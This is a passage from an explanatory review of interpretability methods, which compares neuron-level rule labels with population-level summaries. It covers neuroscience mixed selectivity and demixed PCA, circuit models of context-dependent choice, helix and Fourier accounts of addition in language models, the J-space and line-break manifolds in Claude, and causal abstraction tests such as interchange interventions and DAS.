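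Which features belong to the family depends on the method. Joint activity does not link "short" to "starts with S", because one is inactive when the other is active. Comparing directions would probably miss the link too, because the vector of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction, far below the threshold of 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2. A dictionary of feature vectors might find the shared component, but it would also place "short" in families for other aspects of its meaning. The weekday cluster has stronger support than families based only on joint activity or similar vectors, because changing a position in its plane changes the model's answer to the expected day.

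## Population analysis in neuroscience and what it found in networks

Two coordinates, which give a day's position in a plane, summarize the many features in the weekday cluster. Neuroscientists adopted similar summaries for brain recordings, largely because labels for single cells did not explain enough. In the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, one cell's firing rate may depend on what an animal sees, what it is about to do and which rule applies.

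### Cells that respond to mixtures

This property is known as mixed selectivity. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analyzed recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. They could decode every aspect of the task from the population, even after removing single cells' selectivity for that aspect.

Mixing can also make a task easier to solve. Suppose a monkey must judge the color of some dots under one rule and their motion under another. If separate cells carry color, motion and the rule, no fixed weighted sum of their activity always gives the right choice. When color and motion point to different answers, the rule determines which one needs the larger weight. Cells that respond to combinations, such as "red under the color rule", solve this problem because they contribute to the sum only when that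 rule applies.

Finding such cells does not show that a network learned to use them. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports that in a simulated network with random connections, 99.9% of 1,000 neurons showed mixed selectivity. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) reports that random wiring explains only part of the mixing recorded in monkeys. It is also unclear how common combination cells are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited evidence of them in the two brain areas it compared.

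### Reading color from two cells

A made-up example with two cells shows how a population can carry a clear signal that its members lack. Let c be 1 for red dots and −1 for green dots, and let m be 1 for rightward and −1 for leftward motion. The firing rates, in spikes per second, are

A = 10 + 2c + 6m

B = 10 + 2c − 3m

| Dots | Cell A | Cell B | A + 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, moving right | 18 | 9 | 36 |
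| Red, moving left | 6 | 15 | 36 |
| Green, moving right | 14 | 5 | 24 |
| Green, moving left | 2 | 11 | 24 |

No cutoff on either cell's firing rate separates red from green. Cell A, for instance, fires at 14 for one green stimulus and at 6 for one red stimulus. In the sum A + 2B, the effects of motion cancel, so the sum depends only on color.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is one of several ways to find such sums. It uses only the activity, not what the animal saw. Among weights whose squares add up to 1, it chooses those that make the sum vary the most, then looks for further sums at right angles to those it already has. Here the first component is about 0.92A − 0.39B. It captures 87% of the variance, so it summarizes the activity well. But relative to its average it equals 1.1c + 6.7m, which mixes the two variables and makes it a poor summary of color.

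Targeted dimensionality reduction starts from the task variables. A regression estimates how much each cell's rate depends on each variable, which gives the pattern (2, 2) for color and (6, −3) for motion. Using the color pattern as weights would give 2A + 2B, which still varies with motion. The method therefore makes the axes perpendicular by removing the part of the color pattern that overlaps with the motion pattern. This leaves weights in the ratio 1 to 2, as in A + 2B. The order matters because the motion axis, which is left unchanged here, still picks up a little color.

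Demixed PCA, which Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) present in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, tries to separate the variables and also preserve the activity. For each task variable φ, it minimizes

‖X_φ − F_φ D_φ X‖²

X contains the activity, and X_φ contains its average for each value of the variable. D_φ reads the variable from the activity, and F_φ turns the result back into firing rates. In the example, D_φ uses A + 2B, which is 6 above its average for red and 6 below it for green. F_φ converts this into a change of 2 in each cell, which exactly matches the average effect of color. The weights for reading color are in the ratio 1 to 2, but color changes the two cells equally. Ordinary PCA cannot capture this difference because it uses the same weights to read the activity and to reconstruct it.

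Kobak and colleagues tried these methods on 832 cells from monkeys that compared two vibrations on a fingertip. Targeted reduction explained 22% of the variance with two components, and ordinary PCA explained 69% with its first six, so the comparison is uneven. With equal numbers of components, demixed PCA explained nearly as much variance as ordinary PCA and separated the stimulus from the decision much better.

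In four datasets from monkeys and rats, 65% to 90% of the non-noise variance in neural activity followed the same time course regardless of the stimulus or decision. A summary can therefore explain most of the activity yet contain very little about how the animal chose.

### Choosing between color and motion

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues studied a real version of the task with two rules. They showed two macaques a display of moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether the monkey should judge the main direction of motion or the main color, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The strength of the motion and color signals varied from trial to trial, and the same dots could require opposite answers under the two rules.

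The team recorded 388 single cells and 1,014 signals that each combined several nearby cells. They recorded most of these in separate sessions and pooled them. To reduce noise, they kept only the first 12 principal components. They then used targeted reduction to define axes for choice, motion, color and context (the current rule).

While the dots were visible, the population's activity moved gradually along the choice axis towards the monkey's eventual choice. Motion and color also moved the activity along their own axes, whether or not they were relevant. In one monkey, strong irrelevant motion caused a larger shift along the motion axis than relevant motion of medium strength, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choice, which the relevant motion affected strongly.

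This is evidence against the idea that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. The evidence is stronger for motion than for color, because the color signal in the second monkey was ambiguous. Mante and colleagues also rejected two alternatives in which the axis for the input or the choice turns when the rule changes, because the axes stayed nearly the same under both rules.

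To look for a mechanism that fits these results, the team trained an artificial recurrent network, in which units feed their activity back to one another. They specified the correct answers but not how to reach them. The network reproduced the main patterns in the monkeys' neural activity, although its motion and color signals lasted until the end of the stimulus, while the monkeys' faded earlier.

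Without any motion or color input, the network could rest at many points along an approximate line, called a line attractor. Evidence moved the activity along this line, so the activity's position reflected the total evidence so far. Each end of the line was a stable state corresponding to one of the choices.

Both kinds of input initially pushed the activity along the line under either rule. The difference came afterwards, as the activity settled back onto the line. It always settled along a path at right angles to a direction that Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, s. If i is a brief input and r is the direction of the line, the final movement along the line is therefore

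(s · i) / (s · r)

Suppose the line runs along r = (1, 0) and a motion signal pushes the activity from (0, 0) by i = (1, 1). If the selection vector s is (1, 1) under the motion rule, the activity settles at (2, 0), twice as far along the line as the signal first pushed it. If s is (1, −1) under the color rule, the activity returns to (0, 0). Because the rule changes the selection vector, an input can enter the network without having a lasting effect.

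### A circuit that suppresses the irrelevant input

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, found strong suppression of irrelevant inputs in the same monkey recordings. Their summary is a small circuit that must perform the task as well as reproduce the activity. It has eight nodes, two each for context, color, motion and choice:

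y = Qx

dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)

z = w_out x

Here y is the cells' activity, x is the nodes' activity, u is the input and z is the choice. Q spreads each node's activity over many cells. The matrix w_rec contains the connections between the nodes, and f sets negative values to zero. Fitting adjusts the whole model to reduce errors in both the activity and the choices.

Langdon and Engel first fitted the circuit to artificial recurrent networks with 50 units. In their main example, the circuit explained 96% of the variance in activity on test data. The node for each rule, motion or color, inhibited the nodes for the other feature. Color and motion nodes excited the matching choice.

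They then checked this circuit against the network's full connection matrix, W, which they had not used in the fitting. According to the theory, QᵀWQ should approximately equal w_rec. The correlation between the two was 0.89.

By the same equations, changing the small circuit's connection from node j to node i corresponds to adding a multiple of qᵢqⱼᵀ to the full network's weights W, where qᵢ and qⱼ are the nodes' patterns of activity over the 50 units. When Langdon and Engel weakened inhibition from the motion rule to the color nodes in this way, color began to influence decisions about motion, as expected from the circuit. Weakening the connection from red to the right-hand choice made the network choose right less often under the color rule.

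When they fitted the circuit to the monkey recordings, it also inhibited the irrelevant input, and the corresponding signals were much weaker. They then removed all connections between the nodes and refitted the model to find out why Mante and colleagues had seen little suppression. Without the connections, most of the suppression disappeared.

### Why two summaries of the same activity can disagree

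Two correct summaries of a network's activity can disagree because the network may carry several copies of the same information. Suppose that cell G signals motion only under the motion rule, cell H signals it under both rules, and only G affects the choice. A method that selects the activity that best tracks motion across all trials will use H and show no suppression. A method that must also account for the choices will use G and show that the motion signal disappears under the color rule.

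Stimulating the cells separately would reveal which one drives the choice, but recording more ordinary trials would not. Langdon and Engel ran an equivalent test in an artificial network. They trained a linear decoder to read motion from the network's activity and found little suppression along the decoder's axis. Pushing the activity along this axis had little effect on the network's choices, while an equally large push along the circuit's motion axis shifted them towards the matching answer.

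This experiment settles the question for the artificial network but not for the monkeys, whose cells the researchers could not stimulate in this way. They instead looked at trials on which color and motion favored different choices. The irrelevant signal was suppressed less when the monkeys made an error, as the theory predicts. This supports the theory, but something else, such as a lapse in attention, could cause both the error and the weaker suppression.

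The circuit also describes only part of the recorded activity. Its eight directions contained 11% of the total variance in one monkey and 7% in the other. The model fitted the activity within those directions well, with an r² of 0.88 for the first monkey and 0.76 for the second.

The line attractor and the inhibitory circuit can both be correct descriptions of how the artificial networks work. Langdon and Engel also found a selection vector in their own networks, and they consider it a local, linear description of the inhibitory mechanism. They trained 200 networks from different random starting points. The resulting circuits fell into three groups with different balances of excitation and inhibition, but all of them suppressed the irrelevant input.

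Several mechanisms remain possible for the brain. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (2024), Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani fitted two kinds of model to prefrontal recordings. When the rule changed, one model changed the interactions within the population and the other slightly changed the inputs. Both models fitted the recordings equally well.

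*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* explains why the size of a change in the input is a poor guide to its importance. If the rule changes the input by Δ and s̄ is the average selection direction, the input change affects the decision by Δ · s̄. A small change along s̄ can therefore matter more than a large one at right angles to it, which has no effect. The study's data are evidence against complete filtering of irrelevant information, but the paper cites results on both sides and describes the question as open.

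### Whether cells form distinct types

Each node in Langdon and Engel's circuit has a simple label, such as "red" or "motion rule", and is a pattern over many cells. Each cell can take part in several patterns, so a node need not have its own separate set of cells. A cell's complicated responses can therefore be a mixture of simple signals.

Cells could still fall into types, with each type using a characteristic mixture. Kobak and colleagues tested this by representing each cell as a point whose coordinates were how strongly the cell expressed each of the 15 leading demixed components. Distinct types should form separate clouds of points. They searched for points that were in dense regions but far from any denser region, and found one cluster in each of the four datasets. Another clustering method gave similar results. Mante and colleagues also found a continuum in their recordings.

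*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* cites earlier work by Raposo and colleagues for this view of populations without cell categories. Such a population can still contain specialized cells. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports prefrontal cells that respond only to numbers or only to the decision, alongside cells that respond to both. Mante and colleagues also found cells with a single preference, but these lay at the edges of the continuum rather than in a separate group.

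Counting cells by category cannot show whether they form separate groups or a continuum. In a network trained on a color and motion task, *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports that 11.6% of units responded to both rules and 21.6% to a combination of rules and stimuli. Researchers would get similar percentages if they divided a continuum at arbitrary points. Similarly, if a high share of arithmetic neurons match labels from a list, that does not show that the neurons form separate groups.

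The failure to find clusters is also limited evidence because it concerns only the variables in a particular experiment. Cells that look alike in one task may differ in another, or in their connections, which recordings of activity do not show. A stronger test would remove any grouping of the units while keeping the overall statistics of their connections, then check whether the network still works.

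### Patterns that come from the analysis

A reduction can produce an impressive pattern from very simple data. Suppose that every cell has the same response f(t), but with slightly different delays. For a small shift δ in time,

f(t + δ) ≈ f(t) + δ · f′(t)

where f′ is the rate of change. The population then needs at least two components, one shaped like f and one like f′. If the response rises and falls once, plotting these components against each other gives a loop. It may look as though the population performs a rotation, but the delays explain it.

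In the vibration task, Kobak and colleagues found decision components that resembled derivatives of one another, and they suggest that small differences in timing are the likely reason. The components still describe the recordings well, but it would be a mistake to count them as separate steps in the decision.

Methods that use task labels can also fit noise. With 832 cells and only 12 combinations of stimulus and decision, some weighted sum of the average firing rates will almost always match any labels assigned to those combinations. Kobak and colleagues therefore tested their components on trials left out of the fitting and compared the accuracy with results from shuffled data.

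Mante and colleagues split their trials in half and repeated the analysis. The population's path in one half accounted for 94% of the variance in the other. Noise is therefore an unlikely explanation for the paths, but delays could still have affected them, because their effect would be the same in both halves.

Requiring a model to perform the task could also force it into a particular solution, regardless of the neural data. Langdon and Engel tested this by shuffling which neural responses went with which trial conditions, while keeping the correct relation between inputs and choices. The models still learned the task, but their connections varied more than those of models fitted to the real responses, so the neural data do constrain the circuit.

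Shuffling is a fairly easy test to pass, however, because it destroys almost every relation between the activity and the task. A stricter control would use artificial data with the same smoothness over time and the same correlations between cells and conditions, but no other structure. If the reduction gave an equally clear pattern on these data, those properties would be enough to explain it. Interventions provide a different kind of check, because if a loop is caused by delays, there is no reason to expect that pushing the activity in one direction will change a particular choice.

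### Directions for words that a model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) apply a population method to Claude models. They look for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a given word, immediately or later in the text. These directions need not match individual neurons or dictionary features.

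Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the residual stream at the end of the model. For layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h is the residual stream and t′ is the same position as t or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens skips the later layers entirely, whereas this method replaces them with their average linear effect.

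PCA describes activity with a small number of directions. The token directions, by contrast, may span the entire residual stream, because Claude's vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many directions can be active at once, and call the set of activations they can build this way the J-space. They acknowledge that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary.

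When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done" in intermediate layers. Neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In the last few layers, the lens mostly showed the next word of the output. In roughly the first third of the model, its readings were too noisy to interpret.

The team also changed the activity along these directions, for example by swapping the strengths of two words while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. According to Anthropic, a representation of "France" in the J-space lets Claude recall the country's capital, currency or continent, depending on the task. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but did much worse at complex reasoning. Anthropic adds that the J-space patterns are smaller than other representations, so the amount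 of activity removed is unlikely to fully explain the decline in reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory holds a small amount of information that many brain processes share and a person can report. Their comparison concerns what the information can be used for. They do not claim that Claude has the same architecture, and they note that a transformer has no direct equivalent of the brain's feedback loops. They also take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

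The lens chooses directions by their effect on the output, whereas decoders may find information a network never uses. But the lens averages over prompts, which can hide effects that depend on context. In the line-attractor example, the same motion signal moved the activity by 2 under one rule and by 0 under the other, and an average would give 1 for both. Gurnee and colleagues average deliberately, because they want to find which concepts a model can generally express in words rather than how it uses a concept on one prompt. The lens also has directions only for concepts that fit into a single token, although the team describes extensions to longer phrases.

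## Describing addition as rotation instead of rules

Nikankin and colleagues summarized addition in Llama3-8B as a long list of rules, each tied to particular neurons. Other researchers studied the activity of many neurons together and described the same task with a few circles. Each number has a position on every circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The two accounts may largely describe the same thing, because a neuron whose activity depends on position on one of these circles can look as if it follows a rule.

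### Numbers as angles

On a circle with period T, the number n lies at an angle of 360° × n/T. A circle with period 10 is like a clock with ten marks, on which 2, 12 and 42 share a position. The table gives the angles for 18 + 24, leaving out full turns.

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 24 | Total, which is the angle of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° |
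| 100 | 64.8° | 86.4° | 151.2° |

The method has no separate step for carrying the 1. It needs several circles because each has a different weakness. On the circle with period 100, 42 and 43 are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise can confuse them. On the circle with period 10, they are 36° apart, but 42 and 52 have the same position.

The toy network that Nanda and colleagues studied also used circles, but for modular addition. Zhou, Fu and colleagues found a similar structure for ordinary addition in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add two numbers, each up to 260, until it got 99.7% right. They then used the logit lens to calculate how much each MLP and attention block raises the score of every possible answer from 0 to 520, and used a Fourier transform to split these patterns into waves.

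The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the MLP block in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, while most MLP blocks also raised the logits of numbers close to 108. Adding up the five largest waves in the final logits was enough to single out 108.

Zhou and colleagues filtered these waves out of the blocks' outputs to test whether the model needs them. They counted waves with a period of up to about 10 as short.

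| Waves removed | From MLP blocks | From attention blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% correct | 99.1% correct | 5.9% correct |
| Short | 98.1% correct | 78.4% correct | 27.1% correct |

Without long waves in the MLP blocks, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Its errors were smaller than 6 when the attention blocks lost their short waves instead. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention blocks mainly determine its remainders. These roles overlap, because the MLP blocks can partly make up for short waves missing from the attention blocks. Removing short waves from the MLP blocks barely hurt performance by itself, but it hurt performance a lot once the attention blocks had lost theirs.

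The waves come from the model's earlier training on general text. A smaller GPT-2 trained only on addition reached 54% accuracy. The same model reached 100% when trained with fixed number vectors from a pretrained model.

Finding waves in a model's number representations does not show that the model can use them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that these representations can have a periodic pattern without being geometrically separable. In models trained from scratch to add single-token numbers, the structure varied with the training algorithm.

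### A helix in three language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In GPT-J, the activations for numbers contained waves but also a component that grew almost in a straight line with the number. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spring, so they modeled the activation for a number a as

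h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The brackets contain nine values, one for the line and two for each circle. The matrix C, fitted by regression, turns them into a full activation vector. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the data. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the fourth period, 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10.

To test the formula by patching, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first operand and replaced that operand's activation with the one the formula gives for the original operand. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the original answer in each method's best layer.

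| Replacement | Rise in logit |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation, and the line contributes little of that. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, principal components did better, so the helix misses part of how GPT-J represents numbers.

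A line fitted to GPT-J's number activations is too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one with an R² of 0.997, but when they tried to add numbers along it, they got less than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets over 80% right.

Their account of the whole computation in GPT-J has four steps:

1. GPT-J represents each operand as a helix at the operand's own position.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
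3. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on modular addition. Their evidence for the third step, the rotation, is indirect. They found the operands' helices before the MLP blocks and the sum's helix after them. They suspect that the blocks use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they could not isolate this calculation.

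They also modeled individual neurons. GPT-J could still solve 80% of the problems when they kept 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and set the rest to their averages. They described the input to each of these neurons, before its activation function, with waves and straight lines in a, b and a + b. Each neuron's fit takes 27 numbers, compared with 10,000 values for a full map. With the fitted inputs, the model performed roughly 75% as well as it did with the real ones.

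The 75% measures behavior, not the share of neural activity that the helix explains. The description is short only because every neuron follows the same kind of formula, and together the formulas still contain more than 120,000 fitted numbers. In small models trained only on modular arithmetic, waves can be a more complete summary. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports that five waves in the MLP activity of one such model were necessary and sufficient to preserve its solution.

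### How a wave becomes a rule

Suppose a neuron's input follows a cosine wave, and we count the neuron as active when the wave is above 0.9. A cosine is above 0.9 only within about 26° of its peak. For

cos(2π(s − 2)/10)

where s is the sum, neighboring sums are 36° apart, so only the peak itself qualifies. The neuron is active for 2, 12, 22 and every other sum that ends in 2, and anyone looking at its map would give it a modulo or digit label. For

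cos(2π(s − 42)/100)

neighboring sums are 3.6° apart, so seven sums on either side of the peak also qualify. The neuron is active from 35 to 49 and again from 135 to 149. It looks like a range rule with an unexplained second range, much like the ADAG group that is active near sums of 40 and 140. A wave in the first operand instead of the sum gives a rule about that operand.

With a cutoff of 0.8, the first neuron responds to sums that end in 1, 2 or 3, and the second responds to sums from 32 to 52 and from 132 to 152. Two researchers using different cutoffs could write different rules for the same neuron, even though its wave is the same.

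A single wave cannot produce every rule on the list that Nikankin and colleagues drew up. They used operands up to 300, so a wave with period 100 and a peak at 42 would have six peaks, up to 542. Judging by activation alone, no single range around one of these peaks could match more than about 30% of the neuron's top problems, which is far below the 60% needed for a label. A range neuron therefore needs something else to suppress the other peaks. A straight line can do this. For example,

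cos(2π(s − 42)/100) − s/200

is above 0.7 only for sums from 34 to 47. The formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to neurons includes such lines. They also found that the logits favored by GPT-J's neurons often have a period of 200, which could help separate 42 from 142.

Rules about remainders are harder to reconcile with rotation. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 lead naturally to rules about even numbers, multiples of 5 and last digits, but not to rules about division by 3, 7 or 13, which are also on the list. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to read the sum as a wave, trying every period up to 150, and could reliably recover only periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. If many addition neurons really follow rules about division by 7, the circles leave out part of the mechanism, but if these neurons match their labels only loosely, the labels may be inaccurate.

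### What happens when researchers move the state

The rotation account predicts that researchers can change a sum of 42 into 43 by turning the circle with period 2 by 180°, the one with period 5 by 72°, the one with period 10 by 36° and the one with period 100 by 3.6°. The same turns should add 1 to any other sum. A list of rules predicts how much removing each rule would hurt performance, but it contains no general instruction for adding 1.

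The closest test comes from Feucht and colleagues, who used their probes to steer the model in layer 18. For each period, they replaced the state's two coordinates on the circle with

α · r · (sin(2πn′/T), cos(2πn′/T))

where n′ is the sum they wanted, r is the state's original distance from the center of the circle and α is the strength. For example, "What is four months after March?" has a sum of 7, since March is month 3. Setting the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

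Averaged over many prompts, steering moved probability to the intended answers for addition, months, weekdays and hours, although the team had trained the probes only on addition. But they had to use a strength of 10, which places the state ten times as far from the center as usual. Results also varied between individual prompts, with steering working for most targets on "Seven months after January" but largely failing on "Three months after January".

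This is good evidence that the model uses these circles, but it doesn't rule out a bag of heuristics. Setting every circle to 43 would also activate any neurons for "odd", "ends in 3" and "near 43", which together would favor the same answer. Feucht and colleagues chose a target for each run instead of applying one fixed turn to many different sums. A fixed turn at normal strength would be a better test, because if the model adds by rotation, every answer should change by the same amount.

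Another experiment by Feucht and colleagues gives more specific support for waves. When they copied the part of the state that carries the answer from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, because August is month 8 and 8 + 6 = 14. The probability of 114 also rose, and 114 was sometimes the top answer. The periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, and something else must normally separate them. A rule for "sums near 14" would not explain why 114 became more likely. They suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds digit in questions about months because it never needs that digit there.

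GPT-J's mistakes are weaker evidence for the rotation account. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. This fits rotation, because numbers 10 apart differ only on the circle with period 100, but a combination of rules for last digits and rough size would produce the same mistakes. The pattern may also be limited to short sums. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work on ten-digit addition in which wrong answers tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal over a digit boundary.

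### What each side makes of the other's neurons

Kantamneni and Tegmark respond to the heuristics account mainly by limiting their own claim. The helix for the sum explained the last position less well in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They also note that Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama3-8B that look different from those in GPT-J. They think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because each of its neurons multiplies two numbers, and that the Clock algorithm could be one of several methods working together. They did not investigate this further, so the detailed evidence for rotation comes from GPT-J, not from Llama, where the most detailed work on rules was done.

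Feucht and colleagues sorted 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by period. Each neuron writes a vector that lies mostly in the plane of the circle with the same period, and the vectors for one period sum to a vector that points roughly towards the correct position on that circle.

A neuron that implements a rule can also be part of a rotation. On questions such as "What time will it be in six hours?", one neuron with period 5 has two factors. One responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. The neuron therefore detects a particular combination of inputs, which is a rule like those described by Nikankin and colleagues. It also works with the other neurons of period 5 to help perform the rotation.

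The identity for cos(x + y) also requires multiplying a factor for x by a factor for y, so Llama's more complicated neurons may make rotation easier. However, the two factors clearly separate the inputs only in questions about months, weekdays and hours. In plain addition, both factors of all 28 neurons respond to both operands.

### Ten features redescribed as one curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) began with a family of features in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* and then found a simpler description of it. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model must track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives tokens rather than characters.

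The team found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, and two features are usually active at once. The team also averaged the residual stream in layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages lie along a smooth, twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. The ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The position along the curve, a single number, can therefore replace a list of features and their strengths.

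To keep 150 counts far enough apart on a straight line, the model would need very large activations for the highest ones. A curve that bends through six dimensions can separate neighboring counts while keeping the activations similar in size. A linear probe, which is a standard test, would not have revealed the curve. It predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that the model uses a straight line.

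Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In a finer test, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for 42, and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model started a new line, even when they altered only the six dimensions. The swap shows that the model uses this region of its activations, but the swap relies on a recorded average for each count, so a table of 150 averages would have predicted the result as well as a curve does.

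The attention heads provide better evidence for the geometry. The model also represents line width on a curve. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Certain heads transform both curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, which lets the heads detect that the end of the line is near. The team could read this transformation directly from the heads' weights, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the rotation in addition. The model uses several heads with different offsets because a single head would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters.

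Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid, but say the features impose a "complexity tax" by splitting a simple structure into many interacting pieces. They still needed the features to find the curve. Their first attempts used only probes and patching, and made little progress because they did not know which quantities the model represented or where. The geometric approach works best for a known quantity that researchers can measure, such as a character count, and the team has no general method for finding such curves automatically.

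## Testing a summary by swapping internal values

Swapping one character count for another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku changed where the model broke the line. A swap like this can test a summary of a network if the summary predicts the result. Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a simple model to predict such results correctly. It applies to rules, circles or any other summary that researchers can write as a series of calculations.

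### Predicting the result of a swap

To use the theory, researchers write the summary as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a formula for calculating each one from the others. Suppose someone claims that a network adds 18 and 24 by finding the sum's decade and ones digit separately. The causal model then has two intermediate variables, D for the decade and U for the ones digit, and the answer is 10D + U.

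An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. In this example, the base is the problem that the network is solving, 18 + 24 = 42, and the source, 33 + 35 = 68, supplies the replacement values. The causal model predicts a different answer for each possible swap.

| Taken from the source | D | U | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 42 |
| Ones digit | 4 | 8 | 48 |
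| Decade | 6 | 2 | 62 |
| Both | 6 | 8 | 68 |

Researchers then make the same change in the network. They run it on 33 + 35, record the activity of the parts that supposedly represent U, and insert this activity while the network runs on 18 + 24. If the answer is 48, the swap supports the hypothesis. If it is still 42, those parts may not carry the ones digit. If it is 68, they probably carry the whole sum.

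Activation patching also swaps internal values, but usually to see whether the answer moves towards the source problem's answer. Here the hypothesis predicts 48, which is wrong for both problems, so the network is unlikely to produce it by accident.

In the formal theory, which Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) summarize in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, the network is also a causal model, only a very detailed one. The simple model M is an exact abstraction of the network N if

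τ(N with change i, on input x) = M with change ω(i), on input x

for every input and every permitted change. Here ω translates a change inside the network into a change to the simple model's variables, and τ translates the network's state into values of those variables.

Real networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer) / (all swaps tested)

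This test compares only final answers, so its usefulness depends heavily on which swaps researchers include. If the original answer is 42 and the source is 33 + 39 = 72, swapping the ones digit should leave the answer at 42, because both sums end in 2. Swapping parts that have no influence on the answer would also leave it at 42, so those parts would pass too. A high score is informative only if many of the predicted answers differ from the original ones.

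Baeumel and colleagues came close to this kind of test when they swapped digits in Llama3-8B, because a causal model with a separate variable for each digit predicts that only the swapped digit will change.

### Finding variables spread over many neurons

Swapping whole neurons works only if each variable has neurons of its own. Suppose that a network stores a number's tens digit D and ones digit U in two neurons whose activations are D + U and D − U. The activations are (6, 2) for 42 and (14, −2) for 68. Replacing only the first neuron's activation for 42 with its activation for 68 gives (14, 2), which corresponds to D = 8 and U = 6. The network would output 86, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it has no variable for either digit.

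Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions instead of neurons. It changes the activation vector h to

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ(h_source − h_base)

where the columns of R are k directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The formula replaces the part of the vector that lies along these directions and leaves the rest alone. In the example, U lies along the single direction (1, −1)/√2. Swapping along it gives (12, −4), which corresponds to D = 4 and U = 8, so the network answers 48.

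To find R, researchers first have to choose the layer, the token positions and k. They start with random directions and carry out many swaps. After each batch, they adjust R to make the network more likely to give the answers the causal model predicts, without changing the network's weights. They then measure the IIA on pairs of inputs they did not use for fitting.

DAS chooses directions to fit the hypothesis's predictions, which makes a high score easier to get. Even if the hypothesis is correct, the score can be low because DAS was applied at the wrong layer or position, or because k was too small.

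### A bag of heuristics as a causal model

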